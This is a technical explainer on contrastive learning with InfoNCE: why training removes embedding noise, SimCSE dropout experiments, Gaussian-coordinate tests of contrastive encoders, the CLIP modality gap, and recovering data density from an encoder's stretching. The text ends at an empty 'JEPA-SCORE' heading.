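The second inequality depends on perfect alignment. Suppose instead that an anchor has a similarity of 0.5 to its partner and 0.8 to a single negative. At τ = 0.1 the loss is 3.05. Multiplying both similarities by 0.81 would reduce it to 2.51, because the classifier would assign less probability to the negative. So if the temperature is very low and negatives often outrank partners, the bound no longer rules out that noise could help. These conditions are plausible, since SimCLR's best normalised run, at τ = 0.1, picked the wrong candidate for about 12% of anchors.

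Such a gain is realistic in high dimensions, where random directions are almost perpendicular. The noise in one embedding therefore barely overlaps with anything else, and the similarity of two draws is usually close to ρ² times the similarity of their directions.

However, a deterministic encoder can also soften its similarities. It can multiply each direction m by ρ and add one extra coordinate, equal to √(1 − ρ²) for every input. The resulting vectors have length one, and their shared coordinate has the same effect as a higher temperature. Its loss equals the noiseless loss at ρ²β, and the noisy encoder's loss can't be lower than that. So if the embedding space has an unused dimension, some deterministic encoder does at least as well as the noisy one, at any temperature and with any amount of disagreement between views.

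The remaining case is noise that differs between inputs. In high dimensions, this acts roughly like a separate temperature for each input, which an encoder with unit-length embeddings can't reproduce exactly. A little noise might therefore help with an ambiguous photograph. Zhao and colleagues' identity for the excess loss shows that no noisy encoder reaches the lowest possible loss, because noise makes partners' embeddings differ, but it doesn't establish what is best for an encoder that is far from ideal. The Apple encoder could learn a different variance for each photograph, and its variance still went to zero.

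This argument applies to programs that draw an embedding, compute the InfoNCE loss and average the losses over many draws. A loss that averages over draws inside the logarithm would need a different argument, because the first use of Jensen's inequality would fail.

### Narrow for each input, wide overall

Foster, Pukdee and Rainforth (2020), in *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning*, describe the result in terms of probability. They randomly alter a photograph x and encode the altered version, which produces a distribution of embeddings p(z|x) for each photograph even when the encoder is deterministic. InfoNCE favours a narrow p(z|x) and a wide marginal distribution p(z).

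This combination is also what makes an embedding informative. The mutual information between the input and the embedding, which measures how much knowing one tells us about the other, is

$$I(x;z) = H(z) - H(z\mid x)$$

where H(z) is the entropy of the marginal distribution and H(z|x) is the average entropy for a single input. Spreading the inputs out raises H(z), and narrowing each input's patch lowers H(z|x).

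Suppose an encoder maps each input to a von Mises-Fisher patch with κ = 10 on the ordinary sphere, and the patches together give a uniform distribution. The embedding then carries about 2.0 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm) about the input, enough to distinguish about seven equally likely groups of inputs. At κ = 100 the patches are narrower, and the number of groups rises to about 74. For narrow patches, this number grows in proportion to κ, so a deterministic encoder, whose patches have zero width, has no such limit.

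The information view explains the direction in which training pushes the encoder, but it is a poor guide to how strongly it pushes. Aitchison and Ganev (2021), in *InfoNCE is a Variational Autoencoder*, point out that mutual information between embeddings stays the same under any reversible transformation, including ones that scramble the embeddings beyond practical use. A deterministic encoder could map a million photographs into a tiny region and keep all the information, as long as no two photographs shared a point. InfoNCE would still give this encoder a high loss, because the loss compares embeddings by the angle between them.

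The randomness in the distributions that Foster and colleagues describe also has a different source from the noise in the Apple model. It comes from altering the image's crop and colours, so training can't remove it by setting a variance to zero. Instead, training has to make the network respond less to those alterations.

Training does this only partly. SimCLR applies the loss to the output of an extra network, which can discard differences that remain in the features fed into it. Foster and colleagues found that linear regression could recover the settings of the alterations from the features of an ordinary contrastive encoder. When they added a penalty on how fast the features change with those settings, regression could no longer recover them, and the features became more useful for other tasks. Averaging the features of several altered copies of an image at test time also improved results.

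### Why nothing in the loss rewards width

Some models do learn to keep noise in their embeddings. A variational autoencoder, or VAE, has an encoder that outputs a distribution q(z|x), a decoder that reconstructs the input from a draw z, and a fixed distribution p(z), called the prior, that the draws should follow. Training maximises a lower bound on the log probability that the model gives to the data:

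$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\left[\log p(x\mid z) + \log p(z) - \log q(z\mid x)\right]$$

The last term rewards wide distributions. As a patch shrinks to a point, its density q(z|x) grows without limit and the term falls towards minus infinity, so an ordinary VAE's encoder keeps some variance.

Aitchison and Ganev show that InfoNCE is the training objective of an unusual VAE, whose decoder isn't a separate network. They define it from the encoder by Bayes' rule:

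$$p(x\mid z) = \frac{q(z\mid x)\, p(x)}{q(z)}$$

where p(x) is the true distribution of the data and q(z) is the marginal distribution of the embeddings. When this goes into the bound, the two copies of q(z|x) cancel. The reward for width disappears, and only the marginal distribution is left:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\left[\log p(z) - \log q(z)\right] + \log p(x)$$

This version treats each input alone. Aitchison and Ganev then extend it to pairs, where the same cancellation happens for each view. With a prior that makes the two embeddings of a pair similar, the bound equals the limit of InfoNCE as the number of negatives goes to infinity, apart from the sign and a constant.

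The derivation holds for both stochastic and deterministic encoders. The gap between the bound and the true log probability comes from variation between draws, and a deterministic encoder has none, so its bound is exact. That alone doesn't prove that training prefers determinism, because adding noise changes the log probability as well as the gap. The proof has to come from the penalty for noise worked out above.

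Researchers can keep the variance above zero by putting back a term like the one that cancelled. Jeong, Kim and Hero (2025) do this in *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning*, as do Wei and Yuan (2026) in *Mitigating Spurious Invariance in Contrastive Learning*. How much variance remains then depends on the term's weight. In *Unveiling the Potential of Probabilistic Embeddings in Self-Supervised Learning*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2023) found that when they made the weight very small in Barlow Twins and VICReg, which use no negatives, the variance shrank and the embeddings became more deterministic. The pressure against noise therefore isn't limited to InfoNCE, since these methods also pull the two views of an item together.

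### Noise that training cannot switch off

If training can't reduce the noise at its source, it can only make the network less sensitive to it. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) uses this effect to learn sentence embeddings. Its noise comes from dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's internal values at each pass during training. SimCSE passes the same sentence through the network twice, and the two embeddings differ slightly because each pass switches off different values. These embeddings form the positive pair, and the other sentences in the batch are the negatives.

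Here partners differ only because of the network's own dropout noise. This noise acts like the noise in the derivation, except that the researcher fixes the dropout rate, so training can't lower it. The loss still penalizes any difference between partners, so training adjusts the weights to make a sentence's embedding depend less on which values are dropped. Users normally turn dropout off after training, which makes the finished encoder deterministic.

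Gao and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model, in this way on a million Wikipedia sentences. They tested it on STS-B, which contains sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity of meaning. The score is the rank correlation between the model's similarities and the human ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Dropout during training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 71.1 |
| 1% | 72.6 |
| 5% | 81.1 |
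| 10% | 82.5 |
| 20% | 80.5 |
| 50% | 71.0 |
| 10%, with the same values missing in both passes | 43.6 |

Without dropout, the partners are identical and their similarity is always 1. The loss can then only push different sentences apart, so it doesn't teach the network which differences to ignore. Moderate noise raised the score by more than 11 points and worked better than changing the text. Deleting one word gave 75.9, and replacing a word with a synonym gave 77.4.

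Gao and colleagues also tracked alignment and uniformity during training. They measured alignment on pairs of different sentences that people had rated as nearly equivalent, so it measures more than resistance to dropout. Uniformity improved greatly in all the runs they compared. Alignment stayed steady with ordinary dropout but got much worse without dropout and when both passes dropped the same values. The pretrained model already placed similar sentences close together, and learning to ignore dropout seems to have kept them close while the embeddings spread out.

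The last row of the table is surprising because the partners are identical there too, yet the score is 27 points lower than without dropout. A plausible explanation is that when dropout removes the same values from a sentence and its partner, but different values from other sentences, the network can find the partner by which values are missing, regardless of the sentence's meaning. The derivation showing that noise raises the loss assumed that the two views get independent noise. Noise that partners share doesn't reduce their similarity, and it can lower the loss if it makes them differ from the negatives.

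Noise can help contrastive training, but in SimCSE it helps because the network learns to produce similar embeddings despite it. A network that can reduce the noise to zero, as the Apple encoder could, doesn't need to learn this.

### A related loss that keeps differences between views

Zhao and colleagues show that InfoNCE's tendency to penalize noise doesn't follow from its ideal solution of perfect alignment and uniformity. They do this by studying another loss with exactly the same ideal solution.

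This loss uses no negatives. For each pair of views, the program multiplies the midpoint of the two embeddings by a random length. If the views agree and the embeddings are uniform, the resulting points follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The loss measures how far the distribution of the points is from that Gaussian. When the views disagree, the midpoint lies inside the sphere, so the loss detects poor alignment as well as poor uniformity.

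Away from the ideal solution, the two losses behave differently. Zhao and colleagues start with an encoder whose views agree perfectly, then let the two embeddings of each pair drift apart at random. This worsens alignment but smooths out any unevenness in how the embeddings are spread. They prove that a small drift lowers the midpoint loss if the embeddings are at all uneven, whereas InfoNCE is lowest without drift when the embeddings are close to uniform.

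The reason is how each loss penalizes disagreement. InfoNCE's penalty is proportional to the disagreement, while the midpoint loss's penalty grows with its square and is negligible when the disagreement is very small. The benefit from smoothing is proportional to the disagreement while the disagreement is small, so it outweighs the midpoint loss's penalty. The argument with Jensen's inequality extends the result for InfoNCE to encoders that are far from uniform, because random drift of this kind gives every embedding the same ρ.

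To see whether trained encoders behave this way, Zhao and colleagues created artificial data in which each item has "content" that is the same in both views and "style" that is random and differs between them. They measured how well a separate predictor could recover a view's style from its embedding and content, using R², the share of the variation in style that the predictor explains on new data. R² is slightly negative when the embedding contains no useful information about style.

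| Training | R² for style |
|---|---|
| InfoNCE | −0.02 |
| Midpoint loss | 0.11 |
| Midpoint loss plus an alignment penalty | −0.02 |
| InfoNCE for the first half, midpoint loss for the second | 0.14 |
| InfoNCE for the first half, midpoint loss plus the penalty for the second | −0.02 |

Halfway through training, the InfoNCE encoders still contained a trace of style (0.03). Continuing with InfoNCE removed it, whereas switching the same encoders to the midpoint loss increased it. The style in the midpoint encoders therefore wasn't just left over from incomplete training. The encoders are deterministic throughout, so "noise" here means variation already in the input, as in the account by Foster and colleagues.

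An explicit penalty on disagreement fixes the problem if it is large enough. Of 38 encoders trained with the midpoint loss and various penalties, some retained style at penalty weights up to 0.015, but none did at 0.02 or above. Zhao and colleagues also derive a rule for when encoders retain style. They estimate how much a small increase in style would improve the rest of the loss, relative to the disagreement it causes, and compare this gain with the penalty weight. Every encoder that retained style had a gain larger than its penalty weight.

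The same rule worked for LeJEPA, a method that tests whether each view's embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution and has a separate alignment term. Among 34 encoders trained at three batch sizes, the ones that kept style were exactly those where the gain exceeded the penalty for disagreement. Zhao and colleagues measured the gains after training, so they have used the rule to explain which encoders kept style but not yet to predict it. They also haven't tested the rule on natural images.

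LeJEPA's standard code multiplies the Gaussian test by the batch size, which makes alignment less important in large batches. Encoders started to retain style when the weight of the test was between 0.1 and 0.2 at a batch size of 64, and between 0.01 and 0.02 at a batch size of 1,024. With a weight of 0.05, encoders would therefore remove style at a batch size of 64 but keep it at 1,024.

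## How evenly real encoders spread their embeddings

InfoNCE is lowest when the embeddings cover the hypersphere evenly, but a plot can show this only in two or three dimensions. With hundreds of dimensions, checking one coordinate at a time is easier. In *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution*, Betser, Gofer and colleagues (2026) derived how a single coordinate should be distributed and tested a range of encoders. The contrastive encoders passed, although the tests miss some large departures from an even spread.

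### One coordinate of an even spread

The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1. If unit vectors in d dimensions are spread evenly, every coordinate has the same distribution, so each squared coordinate averages 1/d. Each coordinate averages zero by symmetry, so 1/d is also its variance. In 128 dimensions, a typical coordinate is therefore about 0.09 above or below zero.

The shape of the distribution depends on the dimension. The density of one coordinate x is proportional to

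$$(1-x^2)^{(d-3)/2}$$

On a circle, the values cluster near 1 and −1. On the ordinary sphere, they are spread evenly between −1 and 1. In many dimensions, the expression is close to exp(−dx²/2), a Gaussian with variance 1/d.

You can draw a random point on the sphere by drawing d independent numbers from a standard Gaussian and dividing the resulting vector by its length. When d is large, that length is almost always close to √d, so dividing by it rescales the numbers but leaves their distribution nearly Gaussian.

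The same holds for a small group of k coordinates. Betser and colleagues use a classical result that the distance between the coordinates' joint distribution and a Gaussian is at most 2(k + 3)/(d − k − 3). For one coordinate out of 128, the probability of any event therefore differs from the Gaussian value by at most 0.065, and for one out of 768 by at most 0.011. All d coordinates together can't be exactly Gaussian, because the vector's length would then vary.

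### A limit on alignment

The ideal encoder of the 2020 theorem gives partners identical embeddings, but strong alterations can make this impossible. If two crops of a photograph show different objects, the encoder can't always tell that they belong together. Betser and colleagues measure how much of the original survives in a view with a number η between 0 and 1. It is the square of the highest possible correlation between a numerical feature of the view and one of the original.

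Two views are related only through their original, so a feature of one can't have a correlation above √η · √η = η with a feature of the other. Now split each embedding into m, the average of all embeddings, and a remainder. The average contributes ‖m‖² to the similarity of partners. The remainders have a mean squared length of 1 − ‖m‖², and they contribute at most η times that. Together,

$$\mathbb{E}[u\cdot v] \;\leq\; \eta + (1-\eta)\,\lVert m\rVert^2$$

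For example, suppose the original is a random number x₀ from a standard Gaussian and each view mixes it with fresh noise ε of the same kind:

$$x = A\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-A^2}\,\varepsilon$$

In this case η = A². With A = 0.6, the average similarity between partners' embeddings can be at most 0.36 if the embeddings as a whole are centred on the origin. The limit rises to 0.52 if their mean lies 0.5 from the origin, and to 1 if they all collapse to a single point. When views lose information, an encoder may therefore be able to improve alignment by giving up some uniformity.

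The bound can be very loose, because η depends only on the best-preserved feature. If you could tell from every view of a photograph whether it was taken by day or by night, η would be 1 and the bound would allow perfect alignment, even though that one feature is far from enough to spread photographs over 128 dimensions.

### Two routes to the Gaussian result

Betser and colleagues derive Gaussian coordinates in two ways. In one, they start by observing that alignment often stops improving during training while uniformity continues to improve. They assume that the average similarity of partners has settled at a value that doesn't depend on how the embeddings are distributed. Only the uniformity term of the loss can then change, and its only minimum is the uniform distribution. To extend the result to the raw vectors, they also assume that the vectors' lengths all approach the same value as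 the dimension grows.

The weak point of this argument is the fixed value, because spreading the embeddings further may make it impossible to keep partners just as close. The paper's appendix notes the need to check whether an evenly spread encoder can reach the assumed value.

The other derivation needs neither assumption, but it changes the loss. It adds a small term that penalises long raw vectors and rewards a high entropy, and it assumes that an evenly spread encoder can reach the alignment limit η, at least as d grows. Moving the average embedding away from the origin can improve the alignment term by at most β(1 − η)‖m‖². The added term then rises by at least λC(d − 1)‖m‖², where λ is its weight and C is a constant. Moving the average is therefore not worthwhile if

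$$\lambda \;\geq\; \frac{\beta\,(1-\eta)}{C\,(d-1)}$$

The weight needed shrinks to zero as the dimension grows.

InfoNCE may not need the added term. By Jensen's inequality, its own uniformity term is at least β‖m‖², which is more than the alignment term can gain. So if an even spread reaches the limit η, its loss is within about β²/(2d) of the lowest possible. In 128 dimensions, this bound is 0.016 at τ = 0.5 and 0.39 at τ = 0.1.

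But uneven distributions can have nearly as low a loss. With alignment unchanged, spreading the embeddings evenly over only 64 of the 128 dimensions raises the loss by another 0.016 at τ = 0.5 and 0.38 at τ = 0.1. At the higher temperature, training therefore puts little pressure on the encoder to use the other 64 dimensions. Neither derivation models the training process, so neither proves that a real encoder ends up spreading its embeddings evenly.

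### What the tests found

Betser and colleagues tested whether each coordinate of the raw vectors follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), using two standard tests, Anderson–Darling and D'Agostino–Pearson. A Gaussian coordinate passes each test about 95% of the time. They also measured how much the vectors' lengths vary by dividing the standard deviation of the lengths by their mean.

| Data and encoder | Variation in length | Coordinates passing Anderson–Darling | Coordinates passing D'Agostino–Pearson |
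|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-distributed numbers, linear encoder | 0.08 | 100% | 100% |
| Mixture of 25 Gaussians, linear encoder | 0.08 | 100% | 100% |
| Sparse binary vectors, before training | 0.36 | 30% | 15% |
| Sparse binary vectors, after training | 0.09 | 97% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 trained on labels | 0.5 | 6.2% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 trained on InfoNCE | 0.09 | 96.1% | 94.5% |

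The result for Laplace-distributed numbers, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, is weak evidence about InfoNCE. Each output of the linear encoder is a weighted sum of 1,024 independent inputs, and such sums tend to be Gaussian even with random weights. The result for the binary vectors is stronger evidence, because most coordinates failed the tests before training.

The CIFAR-10 comparison is even stronger evidence because both networks had the same architecture and starting weights, so the difference must come from how they were trained. Training on labels probably gathers each class into a clump, as it did in Wang and Isola's experiment on the circle, and with ten clumps, the distribution of a coordinate's values tends to have several peaks.

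The pattern also appears in large pretrained models. This table shows results for photographs and captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

| Model | Coordinates passing Anderson–Darling | Coordinates passing D'Agostino–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, trained on labels | 0% | 0% |
| DenseNet, trained on labels | 42.2% | 49.3% |
| DINO | 97.0% | 99.2% |
| CLIP, photographs | 96.8% | 99.6% |
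| CLIP, captions | 94.0% | 99.4% |

CLIP's pass rates stayed between 93% and 96% on sketches and paintings. These models differ in architecture and training data as well as in their losses, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the cause than the one on CIFAR-10. DINO doesn't use InfoNCE, so Gaussian coordinates are not specific to that loss.

### What the tests miss

A coordinate can have a Gaussian shape even when the embeddings are far from uniform. The tests compare each coordinate with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance as that coordinate, so they don't detect a nonzero mean or unequal variances across coordinates. Embeddings spread evenly over a 64-dimensional subspace of a 128-dimensional space would generally pass the tests if the subspace is not too closely aligned with the coordinate axes.

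CLIP spreads its embeddings unevenly. Cai and colleagues studied a model of the same design as the CLIP ViT-L/14 that Betser and colleagues tested, and measured a distance of 0.90 between the average photograph embedding and the average caption embedding on MS-COCO. If the two averages are equally far from the origin, the reported angle between them puts each about 0.70 away. Two unrelated photographs would then have an average similarity of about 0.49, compared with zero under a uniform distribution.

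Betser and colleagues also found that whitening, which removes correlations and gives every direction the same variance, makes the embeddings of CLIP and DINO more uniform, so the original embeddings are not perfectly uniform. The paper acknowledges in its appendix that contrastive encoders can produce an off-centre distribution, such as a von Mises-Fisher patch.

The lengths in the table are another sign of unevenness. A Gaussian spread evenly over 256 dimensions would have a length variation of about 0.044. The encoders for the mixture and the binary vectors had 256 outputs but variations of 0.08 and 0.09, which an even Gaussian would have in only 60 to 80 dimensions. InfoNCE doesn't control length, so the larger variation may have other causes.

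### Why perfect uniformity is often out of reach

Wang and Isola pointed out in 2020 that for some datasets, no encoder can be both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform. Perfect alignment gives all views of a photograph the same embedding, so a dataset of 50,000 photographs produces at most 50,000 points, which leave most of the sphere empty however they are arranged.

This obstacle matters little in practice. InfoNCE depends on a smoothed version of the distribution, and SimCLR doesn't use views of the same photograph as negatives for each other. The loss for 50,000 well-spread points in 128 dimensions can therefore be almost the same as for a uniform distribution.

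The number of different items matters more when it is small. In the mixture experiment, each positive pair consisted of two draws from the same Gaussian, and there were 25 Gaussians. A perfectly aligned encoder would map each Gaussian to one point, so every coordinate would take at most 25 values and should fail the tests. Every coordinate passed, so the linear encoder must have kept differences between the two draws in a pair.

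Low-dimensional data is an obstacle that is harder to overcome. If the data are photographs of a single object on a turntable and only the angle changes, a smooth encoder maps them to a closed curve. The curve can wind around a sphere but can't cover it evenly, because a curve has no area. The proofs by Betser and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing any mathematical function as an encoder, including functions that send almost identical photographs to opposite sides of the sphere. For data without repeated inputs, such a function can produce any distribution. A neural network of limited size varies more smoothly, and if an encoder did jump so wildly, small changes to a photograph would make its embedding useless.

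Real photographs vary in many more ways than a turntable allows, but the variation that survives cropping and colour changes may still have fewer dimensions than the embedding. This would cause dimensional collapse even if nothing went wrong in training. The calculation above suggests that the loss would be only slightly higher at moderate temperatures.

### Entropy as a tie-breaker

Even when an even spread is possible, it may not minimise the loss if some items are harder to align than others. In the Gibbs distribution of Cai and colleagues, alignment is a fixed function a(z) on the sphere, and the density of embeddings is proportional to exp(a(z)/τ).

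Suppose a(z) is 0.9 in a region covering 1% of the sphere and 0.7 everywhere else. The formula gives the region the following shares of the embeddings.

| Temperature | Share of embeddings in the best-aligned 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 6.9% |
| 0.07 | 15% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% |

As the temperature falls, the embeddings gather where alignment is best, and entropy spreads them evenly within that region rather than over the whole sphere.

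The 2020 theorem is consistent with this because it allows the encoder to change the landscape, and perfect alignment makes it flat. The two accounts differ when alignment is imperfect and varies with position.

Betser and colleagues also hold alignment fixed in their first derivation, but they fix its average over all embeddings. Moving embeddings to a better-aligned region then brings no benefit, so a uniform spread minimizes the loss. Cai and colleagues fix alignment at each position, so moving embeddings to a better-aligned region raises the average. Neither assumption describes training exactly.

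The Gibbs formula is also limited in high dimensions because it ignores the blurring of the density inside InfoNCE. Cai and colleagues justify ignoring it by letting the temperature approach zero. On the ordinary sphere, the patches that cause the blur are fairly narrow at τ = 0.1. In 128 dimensions at the same temperature, a typical point of a patch lies more than 85 degrees from its centre, so the patch covers almost the whole sphere. Even at τ = 0.01, the typical angle is about 57 degrees. The shares in the table are therefore only a guide to the direction of the effect and do not predict the shares for real encoders.

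Cai and colleagues tested the formula on the ordinary sphere, using an artificial landscape with two well-aligned regions. They moved individual points to lower the loss. As they reduced the temperature, the points gathered in the two regions about as the formula predicts. The experiment checks the mathematics, but it had no encoder that could reshape the landscape.

### Why photographs and captions stay apart

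The analysis by Cai and colleagues also covers the separation between CLIP's photographs and captions, which researchers call the modality gap.

Let ρ₁ be the density of the photograph embeddings and ρ₂ that of the captions. Each photograph's negatives are captions, and each caption's negatives are photographs. Ignoring blur and constants, the loss averaged over both directions is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F_1 + F_2\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D(\rho_1\Vert\rho_2) + D(\rho_2\Vert\rho_1)\right)$$

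F₁ is the loss photographs would have if their negatives were other photographs and the alignment stayed the same. F₂ is the equivalent for captions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. The loss falls as the two distributions become more different, because D has a minus sign.

If every photograph had the same embedding as its caption, the two distributions would be identical and there would be no gap. This is rarely possible, because "a dog on a beach" fits many photographs and each photograph has many suitable captions. The attraction between matching photographs and captions then can't bring them all together, and the term that rewards differences can keep the two groups apart. The latest version of the paper leaves the theorems unchanged but words this part more carefully. It describes arrangements of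 photographs that approach the lowest possible loss when the captions are held fixed, without implying that any arrangement reaches it.

A gap doesn't necessarily harm search, because a component that all captions share doesn't change how they rank for a given photograph. Cai and colleagues compared nine pretrained models on MS-COCO, and the table below shows four of them. The middle columns show how often each model ranked a correct match first.

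| Model | Finding a caption for a photograph | Finding the photograph for a caption | Distance between the average embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE-Core-L-14-336 | 74.1% | 55.9% | 0.85 |
| ViT-bigG-14 | 67.0% | 50.6% | 0.60 |
| RN101 | 49.8% | 29.9% | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 48.0% | 28.9% | 0.85 |

The best and the worst model at finding matches had almost the same gap.

To test whether poorly matching pairs cause a gap, Cai and colleagues first used artificial data in which two encoders received the same random angle. They added random noise to one encoder's angle, and the difference between the two distributions of embeddings grew with the noise. This result is hard to interpret because the noise also made the distributions of the inputs differ. The original angles clustered around two values, and the noise widened those clusters for one encoder only. The simple linear encoders could not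 fully correct for this.

A second experiment with real captions avoids this problem. Cai and colleagues took two pretrained CLIP-type models, ViT-B-16 and ResNet-50, and continued to train only their final layers and the temperature. They replaced varying shares of the captions with captions of other photographs that showed at least one object of the same category. When they replaced all the captions, the gap in ViT-B-16 grew from 0.85 to 1.15, and its average success at finding matches fell from 48.4% to 29.7%. In ResNet-50, the gap grew from 0.85 to 1.08. Replacing a quarter of the captions widened the gap sharply in both models but worsened search results much less.

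The experiment supports the claim that weaker matches widen the gap, though part of the change could come from the temperature, which was also free to adjust. It doesn't show that the loss is the only cause of the gap in ordinary CLIP models. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, also attribute the gap to how InfoNCE is formulated. Cai and colleagues discuss another explanation, dimensional collapse. If photographs and captions each fill only some of the dimensions, and not the same ones, a gap remains even when the rest of the training goes well.

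### What even spreading does to photographs

Spreading embeddings evenly also changes which features of a photograph an encoder responds to. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low-frequency waves describe broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves describe fine detail. In photographs, the low-frequency waves are much stronger. An encoder that copied them would have embeddings that vary a lot in a few directions and very little in the others.

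Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, calculated what InfoNCE does about this. They assume that the embeddings are Gaussian, partly on the strength of the results by Betser and colleagues. The uniformity term then depends only on the variances of the embeddings in different directions, σ₁², σ₂² and so on:

$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\log(\sigma_i^2+\epsilon) + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+\epsilon}\right)$$

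Here ε is proportional to the temperature. With the total variance fixed, the expression is lowest when all the variances are equal. The encoder therefore has to amplify weak frequencies and damp strong ones. If one frequency has 100 times the average power of another, the encoder should multiply the stronger one's power by a factor 100 times smaller.

Alignment limits how far this can go. Noise and blur change the weakest frequencies so much that two views of a photograph no longer match at those frequencies. The best encoder in the analysis therefore discards them and equalises the rest, which Torralba and Weiss call partial whitening. For cropping with added noise, this leaves mainly the middle frequencies, which are weak enough to need amplifying but strong enough to remain detectable despite the noise.

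The theory covers a small network that averages the responses of one layer of filters over the whole image, and it requires image statistics to be the same at every position. Torralba and Weiss trained such networks on six artificial datasets and on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. With simple image alterations, the filters became wave patterns on all nine datasets, as the theory predicts. With the stronger alterations used in current methods, the filters responded to local details.

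Much of the benefit of this simple training came from whitening. A nearest-neighbour classifier reached 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using partially whitened pixels, with no trained network and only 32 numbers per image. The small trained networks did about as well as this classifier with most simple alterations, and better with the strong ones.

The calculation also gives a case where the best possible loss doesn't guarantee useful embeddings. For some simple alterations, an encoder can measure almost any set of frequencies and still be perfectly aligned and whitened. All these choices give the same loss, but some frequencies are more useful than others for recognising objects. Harder alterations narrow the choice because they preserve fewer frequencies.

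### Aiming for a Gaussian directly

If an even spread leads to Gaussian coordinates, a method could target a Gaussian directly and do without negatives, as LeJEPA does. It projects the embeddings onto many random directions and penalises any difference between the distribution of the projections and a standard Gaussian. Because the target has a fixed mean and variance, the penalty also detects off-centre embeddings and missing dimensions, which the tests by Betser and colleagues do not detect.

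In high dimensions, this Gaussian target is close to the uniform distribution on a sphere. A vector of 128 independent standard Gaussian numbers has an average length of about 11.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so nearly all these vectors lie in a thin shell. In two dimensions, the Gaussian is very different from the uniform distribution on a circle, because it is densest at the origin, where the circle has no points.

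Betser and colleagues suggest that penalties of this kind could replace the spreading effect of InfoNCE. These penalties don't pull partners together, so LeJEPA has a separate alignment term. With InfoNCE, the temperature affects both how strongly partners attract each other and the scale at which the loss measures crowding. LeJEPA sets the weight of its Gaussian penalty separately.

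## Recovering data density from an encoder with evenly spread outputs

Suppose a collection holds 900 photographs of dogs and 100 of ostriches, and an encoder spreads their embeddings evenly. The dogs then take up nine tenths of the hypersphere and the ostriches one tenth. A dog's embedding has as many neighbours as an ostrich's, so counting neighbours doesn't reveal that ostriches are rare. The more evenly an encoder spreads its embeddings, the less you can tell from their crowding how common an input is.

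The encoder may still contain information about the data density. To spread the embeddings evenly, it has to stretch the space around common inputs more than the space around rare ones. In principle, we can measure that stretching at any input.

### An encoder built from the cumulative distribution

Let each input be a single number x with density p(x). The cumulative distribution F(x) is the share of inputs smaller than x. Now take the encoder that sends x to the point on the circle at the angle

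$$\theta(x) = 2\pi F(x)$$

A tenth of the inputs have F below 0.1, another tenth have F between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. The embeddings are therefore uniform on the circle for any continuous p. The slope of the encoder is

$$\frac{d\theta}{dx} = 2\pi\, p(x)$$

so the density has moved from the positions of the embeddings into the encoder's slope.

For example, suppose 90% of the inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 10% lie evenly between 1 and 2. The common range gets 324 degrees of the circle and the rare range gets 36. With 1,000 inputs, about 28 embeddings lie within 5 degrees of any point on the circle. But changing x by 0.01 moves the embedding by 3.24 degrees in the common range and 0.36 degrees in the rare one. The slope is therefore nine times larger in the common range, which matches the ratio of the input densities.

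Training with InfoNCE would probably not produce slopes this extreme. If two views of an input differ by 0.01, this encoder places them nine times as far apart in the common range, which worsens alignment. An encoder that balanced alignment against uniformity would stretch the common range less and leave its outputs there slightly more crowded. The data density would then be reflected partly in the encoder's slope and partly in the positions of its outputs.

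### Stretching in many dimensions

With many inputs and outputs, the Jacobian J replaces the slope. This matrix records how fast each output changes with each input number. It turns a tiny ball of inputs into a tiny ellipsoid, and its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are the factors by which it stretches the ball along the ellipsoid's axes. Their product is the change in volume. For a one-to-one encoder with as many outputs as inputs, the change-of-variables formula gives

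$$\log p(x) = \log p_{\text{out}}(f(x)) + \sum_k \log \sigma_k(x)$$

The first term is the log density of embeddings at f(x), and the second is the stretching. If the embeddings are uniform, the first term is the same for every input, so all differences in data density come from the second. The first term also varies little if the embeddings follow a high-dimensional Gaussian. Betser and colleagues found that a Gaussian describes the individual coordinates of contrastive embeddings well.

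The sum makes the result sensitive to small errors. If an encoder stretches one input by 10% more than another along each of 128 axes, the formula gives the first a density about 200,000 times as high.

### When several inputs share an embedding

Image encoders are far from one-to-one. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and an encoder may return only 768. It should also give all views of a photograph the same embedding. The density at an embedding u then adds up contributions from every input that maps there:

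$$p_{\text{out}}(u) = \sum_{x:\, f(x)=u} \frac{p(x)}{\prod_k \sigma_k(x)}$$

(When the inputs that share an embedding form a continuous set, an integral replaces the sum.) A uniform output determines this total but not each input's contribution to it.

On the circle, evenly spread outputs don't guarantee that the encoder's slope reflects the data density. If an encoder wraps the common range and the rare range once each around the circle, every angle receives one common and one rare input, and the density per degree is even, at 0.9/360 + 0.1/360 = 1/360. But the slope is 360 degrees per unit in both ranges, although their densities differ by a factor of nine. If the rare range wraps around five times instead, the output is still even, but the slope is five times as steep for rare inputs as for common ones.

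InfoNCE doesn't rule out these encoders. With unlimited negatives, the loss depends only on alignment and uniformity, so if the two members of each positive pair coincide, the folded encoders reach the same minimum as the one built from F. To recover the data density from how much an encoder stretches its inputs, we need an extra assumption about which inputs share an embedding.

### JEPA-SCORE

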